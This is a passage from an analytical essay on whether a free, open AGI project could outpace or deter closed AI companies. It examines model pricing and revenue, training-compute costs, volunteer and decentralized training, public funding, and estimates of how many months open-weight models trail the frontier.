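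Part of that gap came from the public project targeting medically important genes first, which made Celera's genes less promising on average, rather than from the restrictions. Williams therefore also compared the same genes before and after they became free, and compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Earlier publications about a gene did not predict which of these two groups it would be in, so the groups were probably similar at the start. The results suggest that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

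The restrictions lasted two years at most, but the gap remained in 2009. That is a reason to want an open project to finish first, even if a free version would soon follow a closed one. But Williams does not count the benefit of having the genome earlier. If Celera's entry sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, research may have gained more from the race than it lost to the licences.

A genome also differs from an AI model in that it can be finished. Once the public sequence was complete, Celera had very little left to improve, so it had little to charge for.

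### After DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on math and programming tests, and DeepSeek charged far less for it. On 27 January, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. In January they planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion, nearly three times what they spent in 2024.

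This is weaker evidence against the incentive argument than it looks. A data centre can run any model, so a company that expected free models to win would still want data centres to host them. R1 may also have been too weak to test the argument. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is an exaggeration, but a free product that customers don't use for valuable work can't take much revenue from the companies that sell to them.

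### After the open models of mid-2026

By contrast, Cloutier and colleagues judge that two later open models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, can do many of the programming and office tasks that made Anthropic rich. Moonshot announced K3 on 17 July 2026 and had to stop accepting subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Share prices fell sharply around the same time, and commentators often blamed K3. *Kimi K3 时刻*, an analysis by the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, also lists geopolitical tension and a rise in South Korean interest rates among the causes.

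In August OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% and 20% for two of its GPT-5.6 models, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes both decisions to Chinese competition. They did not bring prices level with those of Chinese models. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and a million tokens make about 750,000 words. In July a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

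These models differ less in quality than in price. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored two points below Fable 5 on an index of many tests, at 30% of its price, and three points below the leading closed model, at 60% of its price. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But the prices come from the vendors' own lists, and the index comes from an outside company.

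Prices for open models can also rise. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had moved into first place by number of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. When the chips needed to run free models are scarce, a paid rival can charge more.

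Anthropic's revenue figures come from its share prospectus, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal.

| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
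| Operating profit or loss | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss | $10.1 billion loss | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Anthropic's revenue includes everything that customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. But each company's revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter when K3 came out. Anthropic's growth was down from 144% the quarter before, though it could hardly have continued at that rate anyway.

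Prices had also not fallen to the cost of running the models, at least at Anthropic. Its adjusted margin, which leaves out payment in shares and some charitable charges, was 15% of revenue. The company's operating expenses include research and the computing used to develop new models, so it must have charged a good deal more than it cost to answer its customers' requests. It blamed the thinner margin mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

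Cheaper models and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the two quarters, or around 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue. Open models probably account for some of that, but OpenAI was cutting prices too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery, along with better models. Closed developers were competing hard with each other, and their accounts don't separate the effect of that competition from the effect of open models.

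OpenAI's figures raise another problem for the incentive argument. The company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter. Investors accept these losses because they expect much larger profits later. Falling prices won't stop them from funding research unless they also change those expectations, and in November 2026 there was little sign of that. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees.

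Investors were more nervous about the cloud companies. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) links a fall in technology shares in October to alarm that five large companies planned to spend up to $828 billion in the year and that AI was using up their cash.

### Why buyers still pay

Closed models earn far more than open ones, which is odd if open models are nearly as good and much cheaper. Nagle and Yue (2025) examined this in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, using OpenRouter data on usage, prices and performance. Closed models cost six times as much on average as competing open models, yet from May to September 2025 they handled about 80% of the tokens and so took 96% of the money.

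Nagle's Linux Foundation summary, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, says that closed models dominate, "but not necessarily because they’re better". According to MIT Sloan, where Nagle works, customers passed up savings of 70%. OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, and it attracts people who like to switch between models, so the share of closed models was probably even higher elsewhere.

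Purchase records don't show why customers stayed with closed models. Switching takes work, and customers may have trusted a familiar brand, not heard of a cheaper model, or noticed differences in quality that the tests missed. Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers gives some clues. In the survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, but open models reached a finished product less often, by 12 percentage points. When asked about obstacles, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security or legal compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said open models weren't good enough.

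This should encourage supporters of the incentive argument. If customers mainly pay for security certificates, maintenance and technical support, another company can supply these for a free model, as Red Hat did for Linux. Fireworks, which hosts open models, is already a business of this kind. Cloutier and colleagues report that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the daily volume OpenAI was selling to software developers at the end of March.

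Most OpenRouter use has since moved to open models, which account for 69.1% of tokens in an undated 2026 count by the investor Tunguz, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Spending has shifted more slowly. Liu divided OpenRouter use into nearly 30 kinds of task and found that Chinese models, most of them open, received the largest share of spending in only seven. Higher prices for closed models could explain the difference. If they still cost six times as much as open ones, their 30.9% of tokens would bring in about 73% of the money.

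Customers seem to be dividing up their work. One entrepreneur told Liu that GLM-5.2 was as good as Anthropic's Claude for about 70% of daily tasks, and that there was no need to use the most expensive model for everything. Closed developers keep the work where a slightly better answer is worth a lot, but the cheaper alternative limits what they can charge for the rest. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open models can set everyone else's prices without winning customers. The head of one technology company told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

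### Companies that did give up

Some companies have stopped trying to build the most capable models, and a few of them now use free ones. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI announced in January 2025 that it would no longer train the largest models. Within months it was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models. The founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, had wanted to build AGI. After they left for Google in 2024, the company stopped training its own large models and later adapted open ones.

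These are the clearest cases of what the 2012 commenter had in mind, since in each one a company that could build on a good free model decided not to develop its own. Cost was a large part of the reason in both cases, and 01.AI made its announcement shortly before R1 came out. But a free alternative makes it much easier for a company to stop developing its own model, because it can keep its customers and its product.

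Neither company was among the leaders, however. Followers have the most to lose from a free model, because their own systems are often no better than the one customers can download. The leaders still have something better to sell. Free models may therefore reduce the number of companies in the race without slowing the leaders, the companies whose haste people worry about.

Meta, by contrast, kept its frontier model closed. It released Muse Wonder, its first model to reach the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in October 2026, three months after K3. Three days later it published the weights of another model. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either model and lacks the sales force to sell Muse Wonder to businesses. A company that can afford to build a frontier model with no clear way to sell it won't be easily deterred by a free competitor.

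### When the free product comes second

In AI, a closed developer has usually reached each level of capability first and sold it for some months before a comparable open model appeared. That revenue helps pay for the next model. If a free AGI came first, rivals would have no such income and would have to finance a better system before they earned anything. The growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue since K3 therefore doesn't show that they would survive a free product that was ahead of them. The accounts also don't show how much more investors would have spent without open models.

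Linux also came second, so it fits the argument less well than the genome race, where the open project had an eight-year head start and had promised to publish everything. Celera entered anyway because it believed it had a faster method. It could also use everything the public laboratories posted, and it combined their data with its own to assemble its draft. A company that thought it knew a better way to build AI might similarly see a free AGI as a rival whose work it could use.

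Today's companies would also have trouble stopping. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and that nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by its competitors. If a free AGI appeared, Anthropic would still owe the money it has committed. It could use the computers to host the free system, in competition with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or to train a better one.

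## Could an open project gather the computing power, money and people?

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing goes into AI. The 2012 commenter expected that altruistic programmers who merged their groups and ignored deadlines would finish an AGI before any company did. Even if they worked faster than a company's staff, they would still need somebody to supply the computers.

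### What a frontier developer uses

Epoch measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. For the end of 2025, it estimates about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 600,000 for SpaceXAI. The estimates are very uncertain. Google DeepMind, for example, could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's computers drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.

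In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to answer its users and the other half for research and training. An open project could leave answering users to the people who download its model and the companies that host it. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of its products. Developers train many small models to find out which designs and data work, and many of these attempts fail. An open project could skip most of the failures by imitating a finished system, but if it wants to be first, it has to run those experiments itself.

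Volunteers can supply much of the data. Several free collections of web text already exist, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models released with their training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. That data includes about 10 trillion tokens of text written by other AI models. Leading companies also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade examples, and a volunteer project would have to persuade such people to do this unpaid.

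Skilled staff are harder to find. Plenty of programmers could contribute code, but few people have managed a training run on tens of thousands of chips, and companies pay a great deal to keep them. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each.

Chips are less of an obstacle than they seem. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, which an open project could also do. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. An open project mainly lacks the money to outbid other customers.

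### What one training run costs

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, except that the figure for Llama 3.1 comes from an Epoch AI list of the largest models. The last column assumes that an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Model and developer | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Cost of renting the chips |
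|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | $8 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision | $53 million |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | $92 million |
| Grok 4, xAI | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | $690 million |

The two speculative figures could be far off. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores. It tested this method on models whose compute was known, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for models that reason at length before answering, because their scores also depend on computing they use after training.

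Epoch AI gives no figure for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held, the largest training run a year after Grok 4 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and renting the chips would have cost about $3.5 billion. The actual cost was probably lower because newer chips do more work per dollar.

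A wealthy donor could have paid for the final training of Kimi K2.5, but perhaps not for the experiments and salaries behind it. Training Llama 3.1 took more than six times as much compute as training Kimi K2.5, so a model with open weights can have a large budget when a rich company pays.

### OpenCog, Hyperon and OpenBGI

OpenCog, which influenced one of the participants in the 2012 thread, is the closest thing to a long test of the volunteer model. Ben Goertzel and colleagues started it in 2008, wanting both open code and a large community that would develop the code into an AGI. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) admit that they "have pretty much failed" to build that community. The project attracted "a few brilliant developers", but the software was hard to use and had no simple demonstrations for newcomers to build on. AGI was also an unpopular subject until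 recently.

Hyperon is a new version of OpenCog that the team designed almost from scratch. It stores knowledge as a large network of linked items, and several methods, including logical reasoning and a form of simulated evolution, work together on that network. This design is much closer to the AGI that most people in the 2012 thread had in mind than a language model is. A small group linked to the organisations SingularityNET and TrueAGI did most of the work. Goertzel and colleagues describe the group as somewhat insular, although it published the code. They also say the early system lacked many abilities of an ordinary one-year-old child. They planned to release a first test version around March 2024 and then look for more developers.

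Two years later, the search had moved on to managers and investors. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a post from about May 2026, Goertzel described plans for a foundation to hold the open-source code and a commercial arm to set up joint ventures. He wrote that the technical parts existed "in early but scalable form", but that the organisation to deploy them was "not yet built". He promised a separate call for the thousands of developers who might join. He estimated that human-level AGI could be as little as 12 to 18 months away, though it could easily take 36 to 48.

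This history counts against all three of the 2012 commenter's reasons for expecting an open project to be fast. Altruism attracted only a few good programmers. Merging has also been difficult. SingularityNET formed an alliance with Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in 2024, but Ocean Protocol left the following year and the partners fell out over money. Freedom from deadlines let the OpenCog team replace a design it disliked, but after fifteen years the replacement was still at an early stage. By 2026 the team had a deadline anyway, because Goertzel wanted the first AGI to be open and thought there was little time left.

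Goertzel responds to the problem of computing power by arguing that a tenfold increase in training compute now roughly doubles performance, and that AGI needs a different design. If that design also needed much less compute to train, the closed developers' spending would matter much less. Epoch's index of many tests shows no sign of a slowdown. OpenAI's best model rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then another 8 points in the eight months to GPT-5.5. The index doesn't separate the effects of compute and better methods, so a design that needs much less compute could still exist. But Goertzel's post offers no measurements suggesting that Hyperon is one.

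### Training over the internet

Volunteers who can't buy a data centre could combine the computers they already own. But training requires constant communication between chips. In a data centre, each chip processes some of the data and calculates a small change to the model's weights. The chips then combine their changes before they continue. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that they do this several times a second.

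A home internet connection is far too slow for the data exchanges needed to train a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model with 671 billion parameters over connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days. The model needs about 235,000 exchanges, so training would take about 5,000 years.

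Most projects get around this by communicating less often and sending less each time:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains that copy alone, on a different share of the data, for dozens or hundreds of steps.
3. Each then subtracts the new weights from the old ones to get the total change.
4. Each sends only the largest changes, rounded off, and saves the rest to add to the next round.
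5. Everybody averages the changes, applies the result to the starting copy and begins again.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Participants exchanged changes every 30 steps. They sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 bits needed to send all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each.

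Anybody could join, so the organisers also had to deal with cheats. A checking program tested whether a participant's changes improved the model's predictions. If the changes helped more on random data than on the participant's assigned data, the participant got a negative score, because the changes were probably copied from somebody else. A blockchain system rewarded useful work.

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. It did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on a test of general knowledge, where LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%, but was a few points behind on some tests of common sense. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought the model might be "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

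Covenant-72B also depended on only about twenty participants. Each needed a machine with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. Participation was lower than the organisers had planned, and they had to lengthen the training schedule.

Ordinary computers can help train a model if it is divided between them. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven groups of layers, and each participant held only one. Data passed between groups over the internet, compressed about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 computers contributed, most of them with consumer graphics cards. They joined 669 times and dropped out 607 times, but the system kept running. The system was 63% as efficient as training on H100 chips in one place.

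That run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. If the 100,000 programmers in the imagined 2012 pledge had each contributed a similar computer, and the system had worked equally well at that size, they could have done 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 40 days, more than Kimi K2.5 needed. Matching Grok 4 in that time would have taken about 6.4 million computers.

Training would probably be less efficient with such a large group. When participants train separate copies of the model, using eight copies instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Epoch extrapolates that with 10,000 copies, a project might need six times as much compute to get the same result. It still thinks a frontier-sized training run over the internet is technically possible, and mainly doubts that anyone could assemble enough computers.

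Since 2020, the largest runs of this kind have grown about twentyfold a year, four times as fast as frontier runs. If both trends lasted, they would meet in about five and a half years. Epoch uses two earlier projects to judge how far this growth might go. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak in 2020. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network, whose members earn money, contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Volunteers could therefore reach the frontier of 2023, while a network that paid its members might reach that of 2026. Epoch doesn't expect internet training to catch up this decade.

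Paying people creates a different problem, because somebody has to earn the money back. Avraham and colleagues want to make it impossible for any participant to extract the whole model, so that its value stays with those who trained it. Such a model would be open to contributors, but nobody could download it and use it for free, so it wouldn't undercut companies as the incentive argument requires. Lidin and colleagues published their weights and rewarded participants with blockchain tokens. That works only as long as other people want to buy the tokens.

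Volunteers may be more useful after the main training, when developers have a model attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computing but little communication between computers. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers to produce attempts for its INTELLECT-2 model. Together they used four times as much computing power as the central machines that updated the model's weights. But the company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place.

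Several of these networks now exist, and they have not merged. Prime Intellect, Covenant AI, Pluralis (which built Agora) and Nous Research each organise their own runs. Nous once had the largest run, with 40 billion parameters, but *The Next Phase of Psyche* announces that Nous is moving to several new models in parallel. The groups borrow each other's published methods, which gives them some of the benefit of merging, but closed developers can borrow those methods too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that techniques for slow connections also let a large company train one model across several distant data centres.

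### Public money and charity

Switzerland's national model, Apertus, shows that a public project can pay for a large training run. It was released in September 2025 with 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Kimi K2.5. Yet Apertus was only about as good as open models from the previous year, whereas Kimi K2.5 came close to the best closed ones. This is partly because Kimi K2.5 uses a small fraction of its parameters for each token, so the same compute can train a much larger model. Moonshot also had more experience and could concentrate on a single product, while the Swiss team put much of its effort into supporting little-used languages and respecting copyright.

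Most other public grants are tiny compared with what companies spend. The European Union's OpenEuroLLM project has a budget of about €37 million. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million in money and equipment to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models in full. OpenAI spends $50 billion a year on computing, or about $137 million a day.

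Charities can do somewhat better. Goertzel mentions that the Astera Institute has committed more than $1 billion to AGI research under Dileep George. George co-founded Vicarious, the company whose $15 million started the 2012 discussion. A billion dollars would pay for OpenAI's computing for a week. The sum might be plenty for a programme looking for a cheaper design, but not for one trying to outspend the companies.

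A large government could afford a frontier laboratory. The United States paid for most of the Human Genome Project, which cost about $3 billion over thirteen years, and it could spend many times more on something it thought vital. But a government that thought AGI was vital would have military reasons to keep it secret, and most public projects that have promised to publish everything have produced results of little military use.

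### Companies that profit when models are free

Companies that sell something else AI users need, such as chips, have the strongest financial reason to pay for an open model. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a job done by AI, of which $60 goes to the model's developer and $40 pays for computing. The chip maker earns $10 of the $40. If a million people buy at $100, it earns $10 million. With a free model the price falls to $40, and if three million people then buy, the chip maker earns $30 million. It should therefore be willing to spend up to $20 million to make the free model available.

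In July 2026, soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, several companies in this position campaigned for open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter with 25 initial signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Dell. It urges American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power, and invest in shared data and tools. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could raise sales of Nvidia's chips.

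OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not at first sign the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backing open AI. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described the absent companies as those that would gain most from a crackdown. That explanation seemed incomplete after TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported the next day that OpenAI had signed. By 3 August, the list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

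Signing the letter didn't commit anybody to publishing a model or paying for one. The letter also says that America's position won't depend on "one frontier AI model", and recommends using smaller open models for everyday work and keeping the most powerful ones for the hardest problems. An open project trying to reach AGI first would need backers with a more ambitious goal.

A chip maker also has a reason to want the race to continue. Closed developers buy enormous numbers of chips to train new models, and the chip maker would lose those sales if a free AGI persuaded them to give up. It does best if free models are good enough to increase the use of AI but not good enough to drive its largest customers out of business. Cloud companies that rent computers to closed developers are in a similar position, and one of them, Microsoft, also owns a large share of OpenAI.

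So the companies best able to pay for an open AGI would not be running the altruistic project the 2012 commenter imagined. Their system could still take customers from rivals, but the commenter's hopes for safety depended on the developers being philanthropic. A company can also stop paying when open models no longer help it sell something else. Meta's decision to keep its frontier model closed is an example.

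### Sharing research and cutting costs

The best argument for an open project starts with the money that closed developers waste by repeating each other's experiments. If five companies each spend $10 billion on experiments, and half of that goes to experiments that all five run, together they spend $50 billion on results that would cost $30 billion if they shared them. An open project that recruited enough research groups could avoid much of this duplication, especially if the groups also published their failures. Most open-weight releases don't do much to reduce duplication, because they leave out the logs and intermediate models that K2-Horizon includes.

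Closed developers can also use the published results, so sharing them gives the open project an advantage only if the project can use them to build a better system faster than a richer company can.

Better methods also reduce the money a project needs. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147, a difference well within the margin of error. If the compute estimates are right, Kimi K2.5, which came six months later, needed about one eighty-sixth as much training compute. Some of that saving may have come from distillation or other lessons Moonshot learned from stronger models. Moonshot reports a further gain with Kimi K3, which uses its training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but each token passes through only 16 of the 896 specialised parts in its main layers.

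Chinese developers have had good reason to use computing power sparingly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's, the world's largest. An open project with a limited budget would also have good reason to do so.

Falling costs help everybody, though, and richer developers can afford any given system sooner. If the cost of building an AGI falls by the same factor every year, the poorer project is behind by

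*years of delay = ln(richer budget ÷ poorer budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A project with $1 billion a year, competing with a company that has $50 billion, would be 3.6 years behind if costs fell threefold a year, and 1.7 years behind if they fell tenfold. These figures assume that money is the only difference between the two. To get there first, the open project would need a method that made AGI at least fifty times cheaper, and its rival would have to be without that method until the AGI was finished. The project could keep the method secret until then and still publish the finished system, but it would have to do without most of the outside researchers who were supposed to make it fast.

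## How far behind are open models, and could a follower overtake?

The best open models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from their developers' budgets alone. Estimates of their lag range from about two to ten months, and much of the disagreement comes from the tests used to compare the models.

### How to measure a lag

An open model's lag is the time between the day its weights come out and the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the open model did at release.

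Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag with the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to rate old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so it was 64 days behind. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open model. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody does, and then it drops suddenly.

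Moonshot needed only 52 of the 64 days to match Fable 5.1. It began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and published the weights 12 days later.

By Raschka's figures, earlier open models trailed closed ones by 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

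These lags all measure how long ago closed developers were where open ones are now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* contrasts them with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's best model. On 3 December the best model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. Nobody can measure the forward-looking gap yet, because it depends on how fast open developers improve. But a company deciding whether to build a better model than the free one needs this number, because it is the "months of lead" in the entry condition.

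### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated open models' average lag on its index of many tests in October 2025 and again in May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. *How far behind are open models* (2026), a study on LessWrong, used 17 tests, some with secret questions.

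| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Index of many tests, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Same index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
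| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of a single model's lag can vary widely between tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open models on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, puts it 2.2 months behind. It was five months behind on AISI's shorter hacking tasks and eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation.

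The extra months come from large gaps on some of CAISI's tests. On a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a partly private test of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%. On three mathematics competitions, however, V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5.

CAISI combines such results by treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and every additional 200 points of ability triple its odds of solving the task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

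Developers can train on public test questions or close imitations of them, and makers of open models probably do this more than closed developers do. The newsletter Interconnects presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on well-known tests than closed American developers do, because they want to be seen as close behind. It also calls their models strong and says it would be naive to attribute their results to test preparation alone.

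Private tests have flaws too, which would make the lag look longer than it is. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may work slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI had access to one of the private mathematics tests in the LessWrong study, and closed models may have been exposed to some of the abstract puzzles before. The study still suggests that open models are probably further behind on real work than on private tests, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from.

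A ranking based on real work gives that suspicion some support. Agent Arena scores models on what happens in users' own sessions, such as whether people confirm that a task is finished, complain, or have to correct the model. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open models but only thirteenth overall, from more than 17,500 sessions. Several models from the same few companies probably took some of the twelve places above it, so the ranking can't tell us how many months behind it is.

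The lag also depends on the task. In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short hacking tasks as a four-month-old closed model. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a closed model nearly seven months old. AISI has fewer of these long exercises and treats them as weaker evidence. But they are closer to what an AGI would have to do, so the longer lag is probably the better guide for the incentive argument.

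AISI compared open models with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. The longer lag that Epoch found for GLM-5.3 in October suggests that open models had not yet made them, although the two organisations use different tests.

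The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. For its May estimate, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Epoch also averaged over levels of ability in October but over days in May, so the change of method may explain some of the increase from three months to four.

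It is therefore hard to tell whether open models are catching up. By AISI's measure they are, with lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. In the LessWrong study, the lag was shortest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues ran their own tests, choosing new ones for each generation of models, and found that open developers took about half as long to catch up each time. An open model needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they take as the start of the current generation. But the LessWrong study puts the lag behind o1-preview at only 4.3 months, because it counts the levels R1 reached on release, while Cloutier and colleagues count the time until an improved version of R1 matched o1-preview's overall score.

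### The forecast for 3 December 2026

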